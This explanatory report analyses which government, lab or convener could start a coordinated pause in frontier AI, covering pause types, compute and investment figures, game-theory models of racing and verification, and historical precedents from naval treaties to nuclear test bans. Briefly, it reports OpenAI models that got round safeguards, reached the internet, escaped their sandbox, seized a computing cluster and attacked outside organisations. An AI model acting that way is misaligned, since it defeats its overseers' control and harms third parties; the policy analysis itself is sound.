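# Which actor could initiate a coordinated pause in frontier AI development

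## What a coordinated pause is and what starting one takes

A coordinated pause in frontier AI development is a halt in building more capable AI models that several companies and countries agree to observe at the same time, each on condition that the others do too. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and also the work of building better ones. The companies that do this work, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. A pause can last for a set time or until a condition is met, such as the labs showing that their models pass certain safety tests.

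In early December 2026 the heads of several frontier labs were saying that development should slow down, but none of them thought their own company could stop alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had reported in July that this view was spreading through the industry. No government had ordered a halt, and nobody had yet become an *initiator*, the actor whose first move, offer or order leads the others to stop as well.

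### How labs make a frontier model

A model starts as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, set at random. In pretraining, the lab runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and gradually adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips in data centres. The computing power, called *compute*, is one of a lab's largest costs.

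A pretrained model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use, so the lab trains it further. It first shows the model examples of good answers, then sets it tasks, such as writing a program that has to run correctly, and strengthens whatever led to success. Staff and outside evaluators then test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network, and for signs that it ignores instructions. Release is the last stage. Most labs sell access and keep the parameters to themselves, but the maker of an open-weight model publishes them. Anyone with enough compute can then run or modify the model, and a later pause cannot recall it.

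Before releasing a new model, labs also use it internally for weeks to months, according to Fist and Khan, policy researchers at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Outsiders rarely see this work, much of which is research on the next model.

A lab can pause at any of these points. In autumn 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, held back the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company said that no incident had prompted the pretraining delay, and that the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September because an internal model had got round its safeguards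 and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

### What a pause could stop

The word "pause" covers at least four different rules, and they leave very different things running.

A pause on training stops labs from making new models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter that asked all labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Labs can keep selling their existing models during such a pause, so they still have income. It is hard to decide which kinds of training the pause should cover. If it covers only pretraining, labs can keep making existing models more capable through further training, which has produced much of the recent progress.

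A pause on release would extend Anthropic's own hold on new models to every lab. Labs could still train new models but could not release them. This would protect the public from misuse of the newest models but do nothing about what happens inside the labs. Fist and Khan worry that if progress speeds up while labs keep their best models to themselves, the gap between what one company has and what everyone else has could become a serious imbalance of power. A pause on release alone would deliberately widen that gap.

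A pause on AI-run AI research aims at *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work. Models cannot yet do this on their own, but they already help a lot. In November the evaluation nonprofit METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI assistance, The Straits Times reported. How far the effect will go is unclear, and Fist and Khan point out that shortages of compute or data could hold progress to its current rate. Anthropic's rule is that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2026) quotes, suggested something much harsher: the lab with the top-ranked model may not use it for frontier work at all, while everyone else may. (Howard does not actually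 want a slowdown. The point was that labs which do want one have an easy way to prove it.)

A pause on new data centres would restrict the supply of new compute. The blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China agree to limit how much data centre capacity each may add, measured in gigawatts of electricity drawn. The reasoning is that recursive self-improvement depends on huge additions of capacity, so even a coarse limit would delay it. However, existing chips could keep running. The limit could also hold back hospitals and drug research, because they can use the same data centres that train frontier models. Fist and Khan make this objection to a recent proposal to ban AI data centres outright.

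### Pause, pacing and speed limit

In 2026 the lab heads used the word *pacing* to mean deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The July statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 lab employees signed, also contains no call for a stop, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Nolan (2026) explained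 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers want the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary.

So these people can't all be counted as supporters of a pause. In June, Anthropic came closer than any other lab to endorsing one. It called for a mechanism that would give developers and governments the option to collectively slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Quartz (2026).

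A speed limit on recursive self-improvement is narrower than pacing. It restricts how soon a lab can use each model to develop its successor, but leaves ordinary research alone. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small version, and Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer hopelessly small. He assumes, optimistically by his own account, that once recursive self-improvement takes off, there will be six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, before it reaches the level of capability that matters. Six waits would then total twelve weeks at 14 days each, or twelve to eighteen months at 60 to 90 days each. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because the lab can keep using the previous model during each wait.

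Rivals might accept a speed limit on AI development because a country loses little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast. It loses more in a full pause, which requires stopping entirely. Amodei compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out his argument alongside easier deals, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

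### Why some people want a pause and others oppose any

The best reason for a pause is that nobody knows how to keep much more capable systems under control, and AI capabilities are still advancing. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). There is already some evidence of what failure looks like. According to Fist and Khan, in July 2026 several unreleased OpenAI models together broke out of their sealed environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. The incident did little harm, but more capable models with the same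 tendencies might have done a great deal.

People like Häggström think slowing down doesn't solve this. If you are driving in thick fog and know there is a canyon somewhere ahead, driving slower only means you reach the edge later. The analogy holds if the extra time doesn't help you see better. Amodei thinks it does help, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, can act and deceive well enough for researchers to learn from them what goes wrong. He thinks one or two more years of this work could greatly reduce the danger. Whether he is right depends partly on how fast alignment research (the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) can go, and no one has good evidence on that.

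Opponents answer that whoever stops will lose ground to whoever doesn't. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, made this case in September. Amodei accepts a version of it. He says democracies can slow down only by as much as their *lead*, the number of months their labs are ahead of China's in capability. If they slow down by more than that, Chinese projects will overtake them.

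Strictly, this is an argument against stopping alone. If China also paused, the lead would stay where it was. The argument applies to a coordinated pause only if the other side would cheat and nobody would notice in time, which is plausible enough to take seriously. A pause would still do some harm even if everyone complied. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and a pause that delays cures will leave other families in that position.

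### Starting a pause and keeping it going

A coordinated pause starts only if enough developers stop at about the same time, and it lasts only if each of them keeps deciding not to resume while investors and military leaders ask what the others are doing. Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful slowdown, as EM360Tech summarises them, cover both starting and sustaining a pause. They are that several well-resourced developers in several countries take part, that the terms for when the pause begins and ends are clear, and that someone checks whether companies follow the rules.

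One scheme builds the beginning and the end into the same agreement. In *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, it runs as follows:

1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause related work.
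4. Researchers analyse the danger and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

A failed test is the signal to stop, so nobody has to persuade anyone during a crisis. The weakness is that everyone must have agreed to this beforehand.

How hard it is to get that far depends on what the labs want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so a lab that stops first gives away its lead. Only someone who can change the incentives, with penalties or rewards, can then bring about a pause. But if the lab heads mean what they say about the danger, each should prefer that both stop over winning the race with a model it can't control. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each side will stop if it is confident that the other will, so an initiator only has to supply that confidence. In September, Sacks dared OpenAI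 and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would expose their talk as an attempt to win favourable regulation. Anthropic's later delay in pretraining is some evidence that it was sincere, although a six-week delay sacrifices fairly little.

### Three ways to initiate

An actor can stop first and invite others to follow. This has worked once, on a smaller matter. In September Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon said his company would do the same, ABC News reported. Giving evaluators access is a far smaller concession than halting a training run, so the precedent is only weak evidence that other labs would follow a pause.

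An actor can order those under its authority to stop. Berkowitz notes that Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for the United States to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. An order binds all the labs in a country on the same day, so none of them has to trust its domestic rivals. It would also avoid a legal problem that *Coordinated Pausing* highlights: antitrust law limits what competitors may agree among themselves, and could apply to a private pact to hold back development. But a national order doesn't bind labs in other countries. The White House has also so far preferred a voluntary accord with six AI firms on internal controls, audits and board oversight, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

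An actor can also convene a negotiation. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently agree that humans always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants the G20, the group of major economies, to reach a deal in 2027, when Britain will preside over it. A convener doesn't need power over the labs, but it does need the other parties to attend. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) notes that Britain needs the United States and China to join. One expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks such talks could be harder than those over nuclear arms in the Cold War.

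A government could combine a first move, an order and an offer by ordering a halt at home and promising to keep it for as long as a rival does the same.

### Four tests for an initiator

Plenty of people can call for a pause. Whether an actor could bring one about depends on four things:

1. *Authority over developers at home.* Can it make the developers within its reach stop, whether they want to or not? A chief executive has this power over one company, and a national legislature can have it over every company in the country.
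2. *Leverage over others.* Can it make stopping attractive, or carrying on expensive, for developers it cannot command? Export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or technology abroad, are one source of leverage. They work best at a chokepoint, a step in the chip supply chain that only a few firms or countries can perform.
3. *Ability to verify.* Verification is the means by which each party checks that the others are keeping the agreement. Can the actor find out whether a rival has really stopped, and can it let the rival find out the same about its own side?
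4. *Staying power.* Can it hold to its own halt through elections, falling share prices and rumours that somebody else is cheating?

An actor can pass one test and fail another. METR's evaluators, with employee-like access to a lab, may well be able to tell whether a training run is under way, but they have no authority to stop it. An initiator can rely on another actor for what it lacks. For example, a government that had ordered labs to stop could rely on METR to inspect them.

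## Where the labs, money and chips are, and what that does to the race

How hard it is to start a pause depends on how many actors must agree and what each would give up. In late 2026 roughly a dozen companies could build a model near the frontier, nearly all American or Chinese. That is few enough to negotiate together, but these companies and their suppliers were also in the middle of what Axios called the most expensive infrastructure bet in history.

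### Labs and their compute

The five developers with the most compute are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the AI labs inside Google and Meta, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks what goes into AI models and how capable they are. All five are American or have an American parent company. In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have made many of the strongest models. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's annual AI Index, which uses a looser standard for leading models, credits the United States with 50 and China with 30, though one company can release several in a year.

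Nobody publishes a full inventory of AI chips, so every figure for compute is an estimate. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold from chipmakers' reported revenue, then uses company disclosures and analysts' reports to divide them among buyers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, of which perhaps 16 million were running.

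For single labs the evidence is patchier:

| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | The 1.9 gigawatts of data centre power that OpenAI disclosed, converted using chip specifications |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | An OpenAI memo's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity, and the size of an Amazon campus in Indiana |
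| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Its Colossus data centres in Memphis, plus smaller sites |
| Google DeepMind | Somewhat under half of Google's 4 to 5 million | Google's statement that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business |
| Meta's AI lab | Perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | Outside estimates of how Meta splits its chips between frontier AI and recommending posts and ads |

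Together the five labs probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video models, and other uses. A pause that bound only these five labs would not cover that remaining compute, some of which would be for rent.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the compute they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of the companies that the labs rent from are also their rivals. For example, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2.

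### Chips by country

Since 2022, about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI based these figures on customs records of chip shipments, plus the chips China makes itself. Its earlier estimate, from May 2025, added up known clusters of AI chips and was similar, with about three-quarters of the compute in the United States and 15% in China.

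The Chinese share is the less certain of the two because smuggled chips are hard to count. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Part of the evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which is generally legal, and Epoch AI leaves that compute out of its smuggling estimate.

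The biggest data centres show the same imbalance. Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, runs one at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's size from satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures. It has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Huawei can't easily close the gap with its own chips, since it will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

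### The money

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. That was about 23 times the $12.4 billion invested privately in China, a figure from the same report cited in ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. The private total probably understates China's AI funding, because it leaves out investment by government-backed "guidance funds". The US government spent only about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, so it can't do much to slow the labs by withholding its own funds.

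The largest sums come from the cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expected to spend $720 to $740 billion over the full year. Fitzgerald (2026) compiled these figures from the companies' reports in *Follow the CAPEX*. They include some spending unrelated to AI. For example, only about $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion went to its cloud division. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend a trillion dollars in 2027, unless the industry seriously starts pacing itself.

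A large part of this money goes to Nvidia. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, about double the year before, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. These figures are from company accounts, so they are much more reliable than any estimate of who has how many chips.

Epoch AI estimates that six leading Chinese AI companies together have about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A pause would cost the Chinese companies less in lost sales, but they would also have less income to cover their expenses while it lasted.

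### How far ahead the United States is

Amodei treats the length of democracies' lead as the limit on how far they can slow down. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

To measure the gap, Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it takes the score of the best Chinese model and finds how long ago the best American model reached that level, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The fourteen-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

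That series ends in December 2025. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. So the American lead in released models has probably been about four months in 2026, or less if Chinese labs are holding back something better. American labs certainly hold models back, so the gap between the best existing systems could be wider than the gap between the best released ones.

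The claim that China has "nearly erased" the American lead probably rests on a different measure. Stanford HAI (2026) put Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. That figure compares scores of 1,503 and 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026) on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. A 39-point difference means that voters prefer the leading model's answer about 56% of the time. The two findings are compatible, since a model can be several months behind on hard tests while most users barely notice.

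### Few parties, each with a lot to lose

With so few developers, an agreement needs few signatures. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a mathematical study of a pause between two countries, draws on older research which found that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake. A pause between the United States and China would meet both conditions. Checking compliance would also be simpler if each government answered for its own companies, because there would be only one pair to monitor, compared with 55 if five American and six Chinese companies each had to watch all the others.

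Concentration also gives each major actor a veto. A pause in frontier AI would fail without Google, whereas a climate treaty can still cut emissions without a mid-sized country.

Each party also has more to lose than it would in a scattered industry. Google told investors that it had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. It would presumably still owe much of this if it stopped training new models. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth is in those shares. A government that ordered a pause would therefore put its own voters' pensions at risk.

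How much anyone would lose depends on what the pause covers. Cloud companies could keep renting out chips during a pause on training, but a pause on new data centres would hurt Nvidia immediately, since 93% of its revenue comes from data centres.

### Why a pause adds parties over time

The group of labs at the front of the race stays small. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, two labs that hold 20% of the world's compute and keep growing at those relative rates would use about 80% of it within five years. A newcomer would struggle to catch up because the leaders add compute faster than it can.

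A pause would give developers behind the frontier a fixed target, and the computing resources needed to reach any given level of capability keep falling. OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4. Two years later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a version of its V3 model that took about a sixth as many and scored higher on Epoch AI's index. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, a small open model, gets results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to better selection of training data.

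Grok 4, released in July 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, though Epoch AI calls that number speculative. If the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling sixfold every two years, a developer could match Grok 4 after four years with less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4. The sixfold rate comes from a single pair of models and could easily be wrong, but there isn't much doubt that the compute needed is falling.

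Open-weight models speed this up. A developer who downloads one can skip pretraining and start improving the model straight away. These models trail the frontier by only about four months, so many organisations that could never have built a frontier model can start from something close to one.

Chips are spreading too. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A country with the money, such as several Gulf states, can turn chips into a working facility fairly quickly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, and that one developer finished a frontier facility in about four. The spread is limited mainly by the fact that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading chips.

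A pause could therefore begin with two governments and a dozen companies, but it would need more members each year. Finke points out that a fixed limit on training compute doesn't stop progress, because data and algorithms keep improving. To hold capability still, the signatories would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would extend the rules to smaller developers who had taken no part in the negotiations.

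### A game with two developers

Game theory helps show what an initiator would have to change. Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or pause. Finishing in the lead is worth 10 to a developer, parity is worth 5 and trailing is worth 2. If either races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. These values are invented only to illustrate the incentives.

If both pause, each gets 5 for certain. If only one races, it gets an average of 10 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of catastrophe, and the other gets an average of 2 × (1 − p). If both race, they tie, and each gets an average of 5 × (1 − p).

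| | Race alone | Both pause | Both race | Pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1.6 |
| p = 0.6 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0.8 |

With p at 0.2, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other pauses, racing yields 8 instead of 5, and if the other races, it yields 4 instead of 1.6. So both race and get 4 each, although they would get 5 each if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't help, because a developer certain that its rival will pause still does better by racing.

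When p is 0.6, each developer does best to pause if its rival pauses, because pausing together yields 5 and racing alone yields 4. This is the assurance game. If the rival pauses with probability q, pausing yields 5q + 0.8(1 − q) on average and racing yields 4q + 2(1 − q), so pausing is better when q is above about 0.55. An initiator in this situation has to convince each developer that the other is a little more likely than not to pause.

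The dilemma turns into an assurance game at p = 0.5, where racing alone and pausing together are worth the same. Even above that point, a pause isn't guaranteed. A developer whose rival is going to race anyway faces the danger whether or not it joins in, and would rather be level than behind. Two developers who both put the chance of catastrophe at 90% can still end up racing, because each expects the other to.

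This result assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two. If a second racer adds to the danger, for instance by making both cut corners, a developer that stops alone reduces the danger somewhat, and racing is a less automatic response.

### Catching a secret racer

Even in the prisoner's dilemma a pause can last if cheating doesn't pay. Suppose both developers have agreed to pause, and one of them considers racing in secret. With probability d the other catches it and matches it, which brings them back to parity. With probability 1 − d the cheat gets away with it and takes the lead. If there is no catastrophe, the cheat can expect

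10(1 − d) + 5d = 10 − 5d.

There may be a catastrophe, so cheating is worth (1 − p)(10 − 5d) overall. Staying in the pause is worth 5. The pause is stable when

5 ≥ (1 − p)(10 − 5d).

Dividing both sides by 5(1 − p) gives 1/(1 − p) ≥ 2 − d, and therefore

d ≥ 2 − 1/(1 − p).

At p = 0.2 the right-hand side is 2 − 1.25 = 0.75, so each side needs at least a 75% chance of detecting and matching the other's cheating. This threshold falls quickly as the danger rises, to about 57% at p = 0.3, 33% at p = 0.4 and zero at p = 0.5. Persuading a sceptical government that the risk is 40% rather than 20% therefore helps the pause as much as more than doubling the chance of detection.

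"Caught and matched" is a demanding standard. If inspectors detect 90% of secret projects, the victim must respond in time to at least 83% of those for 75% of all secret projects to be caught and matched. A lab that has dismissed its research team, or a government that won't believe reports of cheating, could fail to respond even if the inspectors are excellent. But the formula assumes that a cheat who is caught loses only its advantage. If sanctions also took away half of what parity is worth to it, a 50% chance of detection would be enough at p = 0.2.

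Meeting the condition removes the reason to leave a pause that both sides have already joined, but it doesn't start one. If both are racing, neither gains by being the first to stop, however good the inspectors are. This is also true in Gan's more elaborate model. An actor could therefore solve verification without making any progress on initiating a pause.

### What the game leaves out

The game assumes that a pause leaves both sides equal, but a real one would freeze an American lead, which is a better deal for Washington than for Beijing. Suppose a joint pause is worth 7 to the leader and 3 to the follower, and catching a cheat restores those positions. At p = 0.2, the leader stays in if its chance of being caught if it cheats is at least 42%, while the follower's chance must be at least 89%. China's compliance would therefore require much closer monitoring than America's, unless China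 got something else from the deal. Finke makes the related point that what each signatory wants from an agreement may depend sensitively on the size of the lead.

A lead also gives the leader time to react if a follower cheats. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. But compute keeps growing during the pause, and a follower that starts cheating after two years could catch up in under six months. A shorter warning requires more monitoring, and in Gan's main example monitoring costs more than the pause is worth from about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the pause last almost 32 months, while doubling it would make the pause not worth starting. These numbers are illustrative,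 but the shrinking warning time is a problem for anyone who wants a pause of several years, and it is a reason to limit new data centres as well as training.

Every additional developer is one more that might cheat. In the assurance game at p = 0.6, a developer wants to be about 55% sure that everyone else will pause. Suppose each rival keeps its word with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. With five developers, the chance that the other four all keep their word is 66%, which is enough, but with seven developers the chance that the other six do is 53%, which is too low. The spread of open-weight models and the falling cost of training can therefore make a pause fail by adding developers, even if none becomes less trustworthy.

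Nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, and the players may disagree about it. A lab that puts it at 60% would pause without inspections, while a rival that puts it at 5% would cheat unless it expected about a 95% chance of being caught. Inspections therefore have to be strict enough to deter the least worried party. The players can't settle the disagreement by talking, because a developer that privately thinks the danger is small gains by frightening its rivals into stopping. Actions that set a developer back, such as Anthropic's delay in pretraining, are therefore better evidence of its beliefs than speeches are.

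The game treats a developer as a single decision-maker, but a chief executive who wants to pause has to answer to investors who paid for growth. In the assurance game above, pausing together beats racing alone by only one point. If investors' anger over a pause would reduce the company's payoff by more than that, the company is back in a prisoner's dilemma, even though its chief executive believes the danger is 60%.

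Investors don't always push for more speed, though. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13% on 29 October 2026, their worst day ever, after the company announced $51.4 billion of quarterly capital spending and disappointing earnings. Amazon's shares fell about 7% the same day. Fitzgerald calculates that the four big spenders' free cash flow, the money left over after investment, was down 70% from a year earlier. Some of their shareholders might be relieved if spending slowed, as long as every competitor slowed down too.

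## Who started earlier pauses in dangerous technologies, and why others followed

In 1921 Britain, Japan and the United States were racing to build battleships, though each would have been glad to spend less if its rivals did too. The race stopped because one of them made the others an offer. Later attempts to halt a dangerous technology went less smoothly, and a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development did not get anyone to pause.

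### Warships, 1921

On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap thirty American ships totaling almost 850,000 tons, according to American Heritage. The United States had already spent more than $330 million on the half that were still under construction. In return Hughes wanted Britain to scrap about 583,000 tons and Japan about 449,000. He also proposed that none of the three countries build new capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) for ten years. The proposal, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), lists every capital ship each navy would keep.

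Hughes offered to halt American naval building only if the other two powers agreed. He told the delegates that no naval power should have to make such sacrifices alone.

His leverage was the fleet that America could otherwise build. In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson had proposed more than 50 new first-line vessels, enough to overtake the British navy, according to the U.S. Navy. The other two could hardly afford to compete. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes a British economy that shrank by 9.7% in 1921 and a Japanese naval budget that had grown more than fivefold in six years, to almost a third of national spending. Japan's navy minister, who had championed the build-up, admitted that the country could not keep it up. (American voters had rejected Wilson's programme too, so Hughes may have been giving up some ships that Congress would never have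 paid for. London and Tokyo couldn't count on that.)

The conference ended on 6 February 1922 with a treaty. The pause in battleship building, which had a few agreed exceptions and was extended in 1930, lasted until Japan's withdrawal took effect at the end of 1936. Meanwhile, the navies competed by building cruisers, because the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number. Hughes had also left aircraft out of his proposal because anyone could adapt commercial planes for naval use, a difficulty that also applies to limits on AI chips.

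### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting nuclear tests, and on 4 April its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called on the United States and Britain to do the same. The three countries had carried out 231 atmospheric tests since 1953, and people around the world were afraid of the radioactive fallout, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). Khrushchev could use this fear to put pressure on the other two governments.

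President Dwight Eisenhower didn't follow the Soviet Union in halting tests. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), he pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished an exceptionally intense series of tests and reserved the right to resume if America went ahead with its own. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange records that he liked one idea for a reply because it might "make Khrushchev squirm". But he also suggested that experts from both sides study how to monitor a ban. That suggestion probably did more for the pause than the Soviet halt. Scientists met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground ones down to five. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of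 negotiations if the Soviet Union and Britain also stopped.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all hurried to test before the test-ban talks opened on 31 October. The Soviet Union tested again on 1 and 3 November. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but he continued the suspension anyway. If he had resumed testing, the joint moratorium would have ended in its first week.

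Instead, the moratorium lasted almost three years, although little obliged the parties to keep to it. Eisenhower let the American commitment lapse on 31 December 1959, saying in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the country was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The negotiators never agreed on inspections. Washington at first wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory and later thought eight to ten would be enough, while Moscow usually offered three. American underground explosions in October 1958 had made agreement harder because they suggested that the Geneva detection system was weaker than the experts had believed, as the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* explains. Burr and Montford say that the American data on distinguishing underground tests from earthquakes turned out to be wrong, but by then the data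 had strengthened the opponents of a ban.

Khrushchev, whose generals wanted to test again, broke the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The White House (1961) accused the Soviet Union of abandoning serious negotiations so that it could test. The United States tested underground within weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until the following spring, partly because its laboratories weren't ready. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

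The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the American and Soviet governments more eager to agree on a test ban. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and on 5 August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It bans tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. Underground tests had caused the dispute over inspectors, and they became routine after the treaty. France and China never joined and kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

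### Biological weapons, 1969

President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons on 25 November 1969 without asking for anything in return. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he limited American work on them to defence and hoped that other nations would "follow suit". His stated reason was that the consequences of such weapons could be impossible to control. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies, so it was giving up fairly little.

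At first, other countries seemed to follow. Britain had proposed a treaty that only Canada supported. After Nixon backed it, the Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1971, and states signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. It came into force on 26 March 1975. But the United States and the Soviet Union had removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection.

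At the end of 1971, during those talks, the Soviet leadership secretly approved a massive expansion of its own programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) counts 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production. An anthrax outbreak near one of them in 1979 made Western governments suspicious, but they learned how large the programme was only after the director of a major laboratory defected in October 1989. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

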